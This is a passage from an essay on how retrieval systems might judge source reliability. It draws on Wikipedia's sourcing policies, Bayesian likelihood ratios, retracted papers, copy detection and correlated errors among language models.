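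Mosleh and colleagues (2024) avoided that last problem in *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions*, a study of Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Conservative users shared more links to low-quality news sites, even when the quality ratings came from politically balanced groups of laypeople, or from Republicans alone. A politically neutral rule against such links would therefore have penalized more conservatives. This shows that unequal results are not enough to prove bias, though the study examined what people shared and doesn't show that Wikipedia rates any particular outlet correctly. Unequal accuracy probably explains some of the imbalance in Wikipedia's ratings, but there is no good estimate of how much.

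### When one side leaves

The outcome of a discussion also depends on who remains to take part. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, Steinsson (2024) argues that an institution can change from within because people who keep losing become discouraged and leave, while the winners stay, and he traces this process on English Wikipedia.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy was ambiguous in its early years. Some editors took it to mean that an article should present each side sympathetically and let readers decide. Others thought an article should follow the best sources and say plainly when a view had little support. Steinsson calls the editors who were more sympathetic to conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism the "pro-fringe camp". As their opponents won early disputes, the stricter reading gained support. Some of the losing editors left and others were forced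 out, which made later disputes easier for their opponents to win. Articles that had once treated fringe theories as one side of a debate began to call them false. Source ratings later reinforced the change, because editors had trouble defending a theory when they couldn't cite the sites that promoted it.

Steinsson thinks Wikipedia became more reliable as a result, and also came to look more liberal in American politics. For a subject such as homeopathy, the departures plausibly removed a source of error. But the same process would work against a minority that was right, because editors leave after losing arguments, and people can lose arguments for reasons other than being wrong. Later agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. If 50 of 60 editors support a decision and the 10 opponents then leave, the next discussion may be unanimous even though nobody has changed their mind.

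Ratings that retrieval systems take from Wikipedia reflect this history. A developer could check whether informed opponents took part in a discussion and whether the closing statement answers their best arguments. The 2022 Fox discussion does well on both, which makes its closing statement more useful.

### What a retrieval system could copy

The closing statements in these cases contain information that a single score would lose. A developer could store the following with each judgement about a source:

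- the subjects, kinds of content and publication dates it covers
- the evidence and arguments behind it, including the main objections
- whether the reviewers agreed on the rating or failed to agree on one
- the date of the decision and the date by which someone should review it

A system with such a record for Fox News could treat a story about a film premiere differently from one about vaccines. It would then need to work out which subject a page belongs to, which can be difficult. For example, an ADL report on vandalism at a synagogue during a protest about Gaza falls close to the line between two of the ADL's ratings. In such cases the system could use the more cautious rating or attribute the report's claim to the ADL.

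The developer would also need to let people challenge a judgement, because publishers and users normally can't see how a system has rated a source and would otherwise have no way to correct a mistake. Wikipedia's editors should reopen a question when circumstances have changed, or when someone has new evidence or a new argument, and they may treat repeated attempts to reopen it without any of these as disruptive. A developer could adopt the same test and publish its replies to challenges. An expiry date on a rating should prompt a review without cancelling the rating, as the "stale" mark does on Wikipedia's perennial sources list.

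### Panels of language models

Developers could have language models hold these discussions instead of people. Several models would argue about a source and then vote, or another model would act as closer. A panel could finish in minutes and cover the many sites that Wikipedia's editors have never discussed.

Voting helps when the voters make different mistakes. If five models each have a 70% chance of being right about a source, the majority will be right about 84% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time, no better than a single model, if they all make the same mistakes. Language models share many habits. A vote among the 12 models that Song and colleagues tested, all of which favoured Walmart, would have looked like overwhelming agreement.

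Debate could bring the panel closer to Wikipedia's method, since it produces reasons that a closer can assess. But *Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) found across seven benchmarks that simple majority voting accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to debate between models. Those benchmarks had known answers. In a dispute about a source, much of the value of discussion comes from evidence that only one participant has, as when an editor who knew about Tourette syndrome found the error on Healthline's page. Five copies of one model working from the same search results all have the same evidence. They would do better if each had to look for different evidence, with one checking a sample of the site's claims against primary records and another searching for corrections and court rulings.

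A model acting as closer would also need protection against repetition, since Schuster and colleagues found that duplicated text could sway every model they tested. The model could receive each distinct argument once, without a count of how many panellists made it. This would fit Wikipedia's policy better than a vote does.

A developer can rerun a panel of models' discussion with the names of two outlets swapped and the evidence unchanged, which Wikipedia can't do with its editors. If the panel gives the same record of errors the middle rating under a left-leaning newspaper's name and a worse one under a right-leaning newspaper's name, the panel is responding to the name, and the developer can discard its verdict before any user relies on it.

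## Reliability about a particular claim

A record label's website is a good source for an album's track listing but a poor one for the album's quality. A single score for the site can't represent both. Wikipedia's editors split some ratings by subject or period, as they did for Fox News and CNET, but that wouldn't help here because both claims concern the same album at the same time. A retrieval system has to estimate how strongly a source's testimony supports each particular claim.

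### Wikipedia's rules for different kinds of claim

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors judge how reliable a source is for the particular statement it is cited to support. They are also wary of facts that a source mentions only in passing. For example, a cookery magazine's editors may check oven temperatures carefully but not a passing mention of the date of the French Revolution.

Wikipedia's no original research policy classifies sources by their distance from the events they describe. Primary sources are original materials close to an event, such as a diary, a trial transcript or a scientific paper reporting its authors' own experiment. Secondary sources, such as a review article assessing many experiments, analyse primary ones. Encyclopedias and other compendia are tertiary. The classification depends on the claim as well as the document. A military historian's book about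 the Second World War is a secondary source on the war but a primary source on the author's own service in it, so software that gave the book a single label would misclassify it for some questions.

Wikipedia editors may use a primary source only for straightforward facts that any educated person could confirm by looking at the source. For example, they can cite a novel for a summary of its plot, but they need to cite a critic for an interpretation of it.

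Editors mostly avoid self-published material such as personal blogs, company websites and social media posts, unless the author is an established expert in the field. They can also cite such material for what people and organizations say about themselves, provided it is authentic, isn't unduly self-serving, makes no exceptional claims, and doesn't discuss other people or unrelated events. An article can't be based mainly on these sources. An editor could therefore cite a violinist's own website for the statement that she studied in Vienna, but not for the claim that she is the finest violinist of her generation.

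Wikipedia has stricter rules for medical claims. Its guideline *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)* recommends review articles, professional books and the guidelines of expert bodies, and generally advises against primary sources. One reason is that good journals publish many findings that don't hold up. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan 2026) cites an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research, which succeeded for only 11. A retrieval system therefore shouldn't trust a paper just because it appeared in a leading journal. If there is no review, as may happen with a very rare disease, the system should report the single study and say that it is only one study.

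Editors never use a self-published source about a living person other than its author, even if the author is an expert. Warning signs of an exceptional claim include a lack of mainstream coverage, a challenged claim supported only by primary sources or sources with a stake in it, and a claim that contradicts the prevailing view in its field, especially if its supporters allege a conspiracy to silence them.

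### How much one report should change a belief

These rules don't specify how much better the evidence for an exceptional claim has to be. Probability theory does, using odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the source's report, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Goldman uses the same ratio to measure the evidential force of an expert's opinion.

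Suppose a source would assert a claim with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. The ratio is 9, so the assertion multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9. If the claim started at even odds, the odds become 9:1, a probability of 90%. If it started with a probability of one in a thousand, its odds rise from 1:999 to 9:999, a probability of 9/1,008, or about 0.9%.

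Among 10,000 claims of the second kind, 10 are true, and the source asserts 9 of them. It also asserts 999 of the 9,990 false ones. Only 9 of its 1,008 assertions are therefore true, although the source is just as good as before at telling true claims from false ones.

To raise a claim's probability from one in a thousand to 90%, a source's report must multiply the odds by about 9,000, from 1/999 to 9. A source that asserts the claim 90% of the time when it is true could assert it no more than about once in 10,000 times when it is false. Few publishers are that careful, so editors have good reason to want several sources.

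The formula gives a probability, but whether to repeat a claim also depends on the harm a mistake would do. If repeating a true claim has benefit B and repeating a false one does harm C, repeating it is worthwhile only when its probability exceeds C / (B + C). If repeating a false accusation would do 99 times as much harm as repeating a true one would do good, the threshold is 99%, so a report that raises the accusation's probability to 90% isn't enough. This is one way to justify Wikipedia's stricter rules for medicine and living people, even where the sources are no worse than elsewhere.

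Prior odds are usually rough guesses, so a system shouldn't present the result as precise. Leaving the calculation to the model may also be unwise. A passage that is irrelevant to a question has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the model's confidence. But Kim and colleagues found that irrelevant passages lowered GPT-4o's average stated confidence on science questions from 92.5% to 86.1%, and GPT-3.5's from 85.1% to 71.4%. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

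### Hume on miracles, and the lottery

Wikipedia's rule about exceptional claims comes from an argument about miracles that David Hume published in 1748. He held that testimony can't establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. Later writers turned the idea into a general principle, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized in 1980 as "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence".

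The formula makes Hume's condition exact. A report leaves a claim more likely true than false only if

P(true) × P(report | true) > P(false) × P(report | false)

The left side is the probability that the event happened and the source reported it, and the right side is the probability that the source reported it but it didn't happen. Hume thought that all our experience of the laws of nature counts against a miracle, which makes P(true) very small, so the chance of a false report would have to be even smaller.

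The main objection is that we rightly believe reports of very improbable events every day. Suppose a lottery draws one of a million numbers, and a newspaper that prints the right number 99% of the time reports that 402,917 won. Readers rightly believe the report, even though the prior probability of that result was one in a million. But if the likelihood ratio depended only on the newspaper's accuracy, it would be 0.99/0.01 = 99, and the report would probably be false, with odds of about 10,000 to 1 against it.

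The mistake is using 0.01, which is the chance that the newspaper prints some wrong number. The formula should use the chance that the newspaper prints 402,917 in particular when another number won. If all 999,999 wrong numbers are equally likely misprints, that chance is 0.01/999,999, or about one in 100 million. The ratio is then about 99 million. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 gives 99 to 1, so we should be 99% confident in the report.

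Suppose that 402,917 is the newspaper owner's own ticket, and that half of the paper's errors are false announcements that the owner won. The paper is still right 99% of the time, but the chance of this false report is now 0.005, the ratio is 198, and the probability that the owner won is only about one in 5,000.

A defender of Hume can say that miracles are like the owner's ticket. People enjoy telling stories of wonders, and religious movements gain followers from them, so false reports are much more likely to describe a miracle than an ordinary event. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the witnesses and their motives. The lottery example shows that a low prior probability doesn't by itself discredit a report.

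A retrieval system therefore needs to consider what kinds of errors a source makes, as well as how often it makes them. A careless website is unlikely to invent the same twelve-digit part number that a user found on a broken dishwasher. It is much more likely to repeat a false claim that a supplement cures diabetes, because sellers have a reason to spread it.

### Governments, partisans and hobbyists

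For the same reason, a source can deserve belief on one claim and almost none on another. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Report | Chance of the report if true | Chance if false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government denies that its police tortured a prisoner | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| The same government admits that they did | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 100 |
| A party newspaper accuses a rival party's minister of taking bribes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
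| The same newspaper accuses its own party's minister | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 |
| A forum user explains how to reset an old synthesizer | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 |

A government is often the best source for its own statistics. Its statisticians ran the survey, they usually publish their methods, and an honest mistake could produce any of many wrong figures. As with the owner's ticket, the system should be more careful when a figure matches what the government wanted, such as growth of exactly 5% in the year for which the president promised 5%.

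A government would deny almost any accusation of misconduct, true or false, so its denial is hardly evidence that it is innocent. The system can still cite the government's website to show that it denied the charge. An admission is strong evidence because a government has little reason to make a false one, though a new government may have a motive to admit to crimes its predecessor didn't commit.

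Partisan outlets are similar. The party newspaper in the table would rarely report its own minister's bribes even if they were real, so we could infer little from its silence. But if it does report them, the story is probably right. The system has to identify the outlet's interest correctly, since a newspaper may back one faction of a party and want to damage a minister from another.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy seems to imply the opposite, because its warning signs include reports that somebody said something out of character or against an interest they had previously defended. The difference is that a newspaper accepts harm to itself when it publishes a story that hurts its own side, while an unknown website risks little by inventing a report that an oil company's chief executive has called for a ban on oil. A system that finds such a report should look for the statement in what the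 executive or the company has published.

Wikipedia's editors generally don't accept forums as sources, because anyone can post on them. But a forum for synthesizer collectors may have the only working instructions for resetting a model from 1985. Hardly anyone gains by lying about this, and other owners will try the instructions and complain if they fail. A reply such as "worked on mine" is better evidence for the instructions than the website's general rating. The same forum is less trustworthy about which dealer to buy from, because the person recommending a dealer may be that dealer. If a repair involves opening a power supply, a mistake could do more harm, so the system should require stronger evidence and look for the service manual.

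### Retracted papers

Journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers because of errors, misconduct or other serious problems. A retracted paper may still be on a leading journal's website, and a score for the journal would count in the paper's favour. The system should instead treat the paper as giving almost no support to its findings, with a ratio close to 1. This returns a claim to its prior odds but doesn't make it false, since a drug may work even if one trial of it was fraudulent. The paper is also still a good source for what its authors claimed.

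Wikipedia's editors are slow to deal with retractions. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a proper warning in the text. These problem citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before someone removed them or added a visible warning. Editors took longer to correct citations of papers that academics had cited more often, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. They tended to correct citations sooner when RetractionBot, a program that marks retracted references, had flagged them.

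AI assistants have also done badly. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea, 2025), ChatGPT 4o-mini assessed the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers 30 times each. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

Tools that can search still make mistakes about retracted papers. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Each tool had five tasks per paper, including giving an overview of the topic and saying whether and why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers right for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for research, never got all five right. In topic overviews, the tools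 included retracted papers without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases. The sample was small, and the scoring was strict enough that calling a paper "heavily criticized" counted as a wrong answer. Paid or newer versions may do better.

Asking a model whether a paper has been retracted isn't a dependable check either. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. The models identified only 12% to 18% of them as retracted, though they almost never labelled sound papers as retracted. The likelihood ratio for a "not retracted" answer from one of these models is therefore only about 1.1 to 1.2, so the answer offers very little reassurance.

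Chatbots may also judge a paper by its author. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with very many retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of his retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of his other papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of sound papers by other people named J. Boldt. They were therefore less than three times as likely to flag a retracted paper of his as an unretracted one. His record is a reason to read his other papers sceptically, but it can't show which of his papers journals have retracted.

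A better method is for the system to check each paper it retrieves against a current database of retractions and put the result next to the paper's text. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when the models received the full text of these papers, they recognized the retraction in eight of nine responses. The system should also trace news stories and Wikipedia articles back to the papers behind them, because a story written before the retraction won't mention it.

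Even a perfect database would miss findings that later research has undermined but that were never retracted. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. A system that retrieved only the early papers would find consistent support, but a large 2016 study across many laboratories found little sign of the effect. Before relying on a striking result, the system should therefore search for attempts to replicate it, using words such as "replication" and "failed" that the original paper is unlikely to contain.

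## Independence: when agreement between sources counts

If one report multiplies the odds of a claim by 9, a second report that agrees multiplies them by 9 again only if the two sources are independent. Ten such reports would leave almost no doubt. But retrieved pages often aren't independent, because publishers copy one another, rewrite the same press release or use the same language model.

### What a second source adds

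Goldman works out when a second source adds evidence. Let H be a claim, X the event that one source asserts it, and Y the event that a second source does too. The likelihood ratio for the first source is P(X | H) / P(X | not H), and the ratio for both together is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The combined ratio therefore splits into two factors:

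[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first factor is the first source's own ratio, and the second is everything that the other source adds.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once the guru has asserted H, a follower will assert it with probability 1, whether H is true or false. The second factor is then 1/1, so the combined ratio is the guru's alone, and further followers don't change it. Each follower is exactly as accurate as the guru, so measuring the followers' accuracy wouldn't reveal that they add no evidence.

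Even a follower who repeats only 80% of what the guru says adds no evidence if he does so without regard to whether it is true, because the factor is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Likewise, someone who hears a rumour from four people, none of whom checked it, has the evidence of one report.

A second source adds evidence only if it is more likely to repeat the first source's claim when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman calls this partial conditional independence. A source can get its information independently of the first source, as a second eyewitness or a separate experiment does, or it can start from the first source's claim and examine it critically. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of a student who copies a classmate's exam answers but checks them, with a 50% chance of catching each mistake. If he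 never changes a correct answer, he repeats all the right answers and half the wrong ones, so his agreement multiplies the ratio by 1/0.5 = 2. A newspaper that checked an agency's story this well would raise the ratio from 9 to 18.

Independent sources may agree often. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five-sixths of the time will agree at least two-thirds of the time. They are fully independent in the relevant sense if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one person's answer doesn't help us predict the other's. In that case the second factor is the second source's own ratio, and we can multiply the ratios.

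### Ten copies against three laboratories

Suppose ten news sites report that a chemical spill has reached a river. All of them took the story from one agency report, which has a ratio of 9, without checking it. Three laboratories then sample the river separately and find no trace of the chemical. Each result has a ratio of 4 in favour of the river being clean.

| | Counting the copies once | Treating every page as independent |
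|---|---|---|
| Ten pages saying the spill reached the river | 9 | 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion |
| Three laboratories saying it did not | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 64 |
| Result, starting from even odds | About 7 to 1 that the river is clean | About 54 million to 1 that it is polluted |

Each laboratory's result is weaker evidence than the agency's, but together the three outweigh it, and the probability that the river is clean is about 88%. But the laboratories need the same scrutiny as the news sites. If all three tested water that the plant's own staff had collected upstream of the spill, their agreement would add nothing to the first result, and the agency's 9 would outweigh a single 4.

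### When copying is informative

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that dependent opinions can add evidence. (He is not the C. A. J. Coady who defends anti-reductionism.) Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his argument with the example of a weather forecaster. Many sensible people expect a cold day only because the forecaster predicts one. They couldn't forecast the weather themselves, but they know his record and may be good judges of forecasters, so their agreement is a reason to trust him.

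Coady says that Goldman's proof depends on an "illegitimate assumption". According to Alves and Posselt, the assumption is that once we know the first person believes the claim, learning that the second person believes it too doesn't make it more probable. Coady replies that these probabilities measure how confident it is rational to be, and that learning who trusts the forecaster can change them.

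An example with invented numbers shows who is right. You think the forecaster is equally likely to be good or useless. A good one predicts a cold day with probability 0.9 if it will be cold and 0.1 if it won't, and a useless one predicts it with probability 0.5 either way. His forecast has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Your neighbour then repeats it. She knows nothing about weather, but she follows good forecasters 90% of the time and useless ones 30% of the time. The ratio for the two of them is

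(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.12 = 4

Coady is right that the neighbour adds evidence although she only copied, and this is consistent with Goldman's mathematics. Given what you know, she is more likely to repeat a true forecast than a false one, so she isn't a non-discriminating reflector by Goldman's definition.

Barnett attributes the extra evidence to the copier's favourable opinion of the source, not to the repetition. If you had already known that your neighbour trusted this forecaster, his forecast would have had a ratio of 4 both before and after she repeated it. Independent forecasts can raise the ratio without limit, but however many such neighbours agree, it can't exceed 9, which is what it would be if you were certain that the forecaster was good.

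If careful newspapers choose to buy a news agency's stories, that is some evidence that the agency is reliable, and a retrieval system can include it in the agency's rating. The system shouldn't then count each newspaper's copy of a story as further support.

Coady also argues that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people tend to pass on only what they find plausible. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book, accepts the argument about judging experts but rejects this one. People who share false beliefs will find false rumours plausible if the rumours fit those beliefs, as antisemites in medieval Europe did with the blood libel. Alexandra grants that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so. But colleagues have a stake in the truth, some know the facts, and they know who among them is unreliable. Strangers sharing a post may have none of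 these advantages.

### Majorities and different routes to a conclusion

Even when sources are independent and equally competent, the majority can be wrong in a predictable way. In *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, Lahno (2014) imagines three lookouts on an island where there is a 10% chance of sharks in the water. If there are sharks, each lookout has a 5% chance of seeing a fin. If there are none, nobody sees a fin. When one lookout sees a fin and the other two don't, the majority reports no sharks, but there certainly are some.

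The example still works if the lookouts can make mistakes. If each had a 0.1% chance of mistaking a wave for a fin, one sighting and two reports of nothing would still make sharks about 83% likely. Lahno proves more generally that whenever one answer is stronger evidence than the opposite answer, a large enough minority giving the stronger answer will outweigh a majority larger by one. Similarly, a regulator's notice that a car seat has been recalled can outweigh nine shopping pages that don't mention a recall, because those pages would probably look the same with or without one.

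People can also reach a view independently in two senses, which Wright distinguishes in *The Value of Independence between Experts*. Experts may decide autonomously, so that none accepts a claim just because another does. Or they may approach the question from different perspectives, with different methods and background knowledge. Three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve could each think for themselves about a policy's effect on unemployment and still overlook the same thing. A macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a sociologist would be more likely to notice it. Wright compares consulting ten identical experts to checking the same evidence ten times.

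Wright values both kinds of independence because they expose a claim to more criticism, but he doesn't think statistical independence is enough. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. Wright objects that the proof assumes that more and less autonomous experts agree equally often on true claims. Since less autonomous experts agree more often overall, this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false claims. The opposite assumption would reverse the result. Contact between experts can even help, as when two of them combine what they know to rule out an explanation that neither could rule out alone. A system therefore shouldn't discount two scientists' agreement merely because they have discussed the question.

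### Wire copy, press releases and circular reporting

News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press supply the same story to many outlets, which may change the headline or cut some paragraphs. Press releases are harder to recognize because each outlet may rewrite them. A search can therefore return five differently worded articles about a new drug that all rely on its manufacturer.

People often miss this kind of overlap. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why two doctors might give the same diagnosis without being independent: they may have used the same test results, talked to each other or had similar training. In experiments cited in the paper, laypeople failed to see that shared evidence makes the second opinion redundant, though they seem to judge the effect of a shared background better. Repetition also sways language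 models, even when the repeated text comes from a single source.

Under Wikipedia's reliable sources guideline, editors should treat a wire story as one source, however many outlets carry it. Circular reporting is harder to spot, because the copy can look like the original. In July 2008 a student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Eric Randall reported in the *New Yorker* in 2014 that the name had since appeared in the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, and that the Wikipedia article now cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article for it. The *Telegraph* seemed to confirm what Wikipedia said, but the name could be traced back to Breves's edit.

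Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids editors from citing websites that mirror Wikipedia or publications that rely on it. The copying is hard to recognize because newspapers rarely credit Wikipedia, but editors can check the page history to see when each statement entered an article. If a statement was in the article unsourced before it appeared in any outside publication, editors have good reason to suspect that the publication copied it. They can tag the reference as circular, and they keep a public list of known cases.

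A retrieval system could run the same check when a news story and a Wikipedia article agree on an unusual fact. It would search the page history for the edit that introduced the fact and then look for a source older than that edit. If it found none, it would count the two as one report.

### How software detects copying

Computer scientists studied the problem for databases before language models became common. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) illustrates the main idea with five sources. Two of them share only true values, as we would expect of two accurate sources. The other three share the same false values, which suggests that they are dependent, since there are usually many ways to be wrong and independent sources seldom make the same mistake. Mapmakers have long used this principle, adding streets that don't exist so that they can recognize copies of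 their maps.

The difference in evidential force can be very large. Suppose a copier takes a proportion s of its entries from another source and fills in the rest itself. If q is the probability that it would have given a particular value without copying, then finding that value in both sources is

(1 − s) + s / q

times as probable if it copies as if it doesn't. Let s be 0.8, and let each source be right 80% of the time, with 50 equally likely wrong answers. For a true value, q is 0.8 and the ratio is only 1.2. For one particular false value, q is 0.2/50 = 0.004 and the ratio is about 200. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) works through a case with two much less accurate sources, in which one shared value that is almost certainly false is about 49 times as probable under copying.

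The software has to estimate which values are false and which sources are copiers together, because each estimate depends on the other. It starts by assuming that all sources are equally accurate, then estimates who copied whom, which values are true and how accurate each source is. It repeats these estimates, each time using the latest results, until they stabilize. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) credits Dong and colleagues with the first Bayesian model of this kind to allow for copying, in 2009. Their model reduces the weight of the vote of any source it identifies as a copier.

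Accuracy can also reveal partial copying. If a source is much more or much less accurate on the entries it shares with another source than on the rest, it probably copied the shared ones. *Data Fusion* (2015) defines copying to include two sources taking data from a third, as outlets do when they use the same press release. Among other simplifications, its model assumes that copying between two sources goes only one way, but Wikipedia and the newspapers that use it copy from each other.

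*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that software that looks for shared mistakes can't detect copies of an accurate source, because there are few mistakes to find. The software may then count ten copies of an accurate report as ten independent confirmations. Its answer will usually be right, but it will be far too confident in that answer, and will repeat the report's rare errors with the same confidence. The survey describes later methods that model other kinds of correlation between sources, or use outside evidence of influence, such as who follows and retweets whom on Twitter.

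These methods were designed mainly for tables, where two sources give values for the same item. On web pages, software must first work out which sentences make the same claim. It can also look for identical quotations, agency credits, publication dates and links to a common source, which may reveal copying even when the report is accurate. An exact calculation is probably not feasible. Pilditch and colleagues argue that current Bayesian tools work for a few sources with known connections but can't properly represent even a small network whose members also communicate with each other. A system can still group pages that appear to have the same origin and give each group the weight of one report, or slightly more if one of the publishers evidently checked it.

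### Pages from the same few language models

Pages can be dependent even if nobody copied anything. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by how it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that none of them ever misapplies. Some may have discovered the method on their own, but all of them will give the same answer about any particular chicken, so their agreement is worth no more than one person's opinion. If a single person using a different method that is also 90% reliable disagrees with them, the chicken is equally likely to be male or female.

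Ten website owners who ask the same language model the same question are in much the same position. None of their pages copied another, and the wording may differ because models vary their output. But if the model gets a fact about the subject wrong, most of the pages will probably contain the same error.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmark questions and 71 on another, and found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer. On the second set, two closely related Llama models did so in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four options would match only a third of the time. Models agreed on errors more often when they had the same developer or architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate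 models also agreed on errors more often, so better models may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers had become known. Three different companies developed the models, but the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures as causes. But these figures probably overstate the dependence between the models. The study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster a similar error. Two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The matching wrong answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* are better evidence that models share particular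 mistakes.

Both studies tested models' answers, not published web pages, but an example shows how much such dependence could weaken the evidence. Suppose two models each assert a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, so that each assertion alone has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the models were independent, their agreement would have a ratio of 81. Suppose instead that, when the first model asserts the claim, the second also asserts it with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The second model then multiplies the ratio by only 0.95/0.6, which gives a total of about 14.

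A retrieval system usually can't tell which model wrote a page, or whether any model did, so it can't group pages by model as it groups copies of a wire story. But it can look for information that didn't come from a model, such as the publisher's own measurements, an interview or a document the publisher obtained. A page with a photograph of the part number inside a dishwasher adds something to a hundred generated repair guides, while another generated guide adds very little. Human review can also help if the reviewer knows enough to catch the model's mistakes. A reviewer who only corrects the style will let through false claims as readily as true ones, which makes the page a non-discriminating reflector of the model.

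## Due weight: how to report sources that disagree

A retrieval system can weigh its sources well and still report them badly. In the chemical spill example, three laboratories outweigh one news agency, and the system should assign a probability of about 88% to the river being clean. If it tells someone who wants to swim there only that "the river is clean", it leaves out the agency's report and the 12% chance of pollution, but if it says only that "sources disagree about the river", the swimmer won't learn that the evidence favours one side.

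Wikipedia's editors largely avoid the first task, but they have detailed rules for the second.

### Space, attribution and false balance

Under the due weight rule, the space a view gets depends on its prominence in reliable sources, not on its popularity. If a third of the public believes something that almost no specialist accepts, the article should reflect the specialists' view. Editors consider placement, images and sentence structure as well as length. Wikipedia gives the example of a sentence in which Simon Wiesenthal, who hunted Nazi war criminals, calls the Holocaust a programme of extermination and the writer David Irving disputes it. Naming one person on each side makes a tiny minority look as large as the overwhelming majority, which journalists call false balance.

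In 2003 Jimmy Wales proposed a test that editors still cite. If most experts hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should be able to name prominent supporters. If hardly anyone holds it, it doesn't belong in Wikipedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in an article about the view itself. Wikipedia therefore discusses modern belief in a flat Earth in a separate article rather than in the article on the Earth.

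Wikipedia editors state uncontested facts without naming a source in the sentence, and attribute only opinions and those factual claims on which reliable sources seriously disagree. Needless attribution can mislead. "According to NASA, the Earth is round" is accurate, but it suggests that somebody credible thinks otherwise.

A retrieval system can't measure how prominent a view is by counting search results. Someone who asks "why do vaccines cause autism" will probably get more pages that accept the premise than someone who asks whether they do, and several of those pages may be copies of one another. A systematic review, a survey of specialists or a joint statement by professional bodies is better evidence of how opinion in a field is divided.

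### Correct minorities, blind spots and oral knowledge

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Two researchers in Perth, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium caused many ulcers. They were right, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. An encyclopedia that followed the due weight rule in 1985 would have given most of its article on ulcers to the wrong theory.

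Critics of the rule call it conservative because it favours the views currently found in established sources. Its defenders reply that an encyclopedia should follow expert opinion and not try to lead it. Suppose that 100 theories contradict the consensus in their fields and 3 of them are right. Editors who presented all 100 as equal to the consensus would mislead readers about 97 of them, and they would have to outperform the specialists to pick out the right 3. An early version of Wikipedia's policy required editors not to imply that any side was correct, which would have led to more favourable treatment of Marshall and Warren, but also of astrologers.

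The defenders are right about what an encyclopedia should state as fact. Their argument is a weaker reason for omitting a view entirely, which the rule doesn't usually require. Marshall and Warren published their findings in *The Lancet* in 1984, so an editor could have named them as prominent supporters of a minority view. The rule does the most harm when a correct view has too few supporters to be mentioned at all.

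A retrieval system can also check whether people who hold the majority view had seen the minority's evidence. A 1980 textbook that blames ulcers on acid doesn't dispute the 1984 discovery that bacteria cause them, because it was written before the discovery. A system that counts the textbook as a vote against the discovery is treating an outdated source as if it had considered the new evidence and rejected it.

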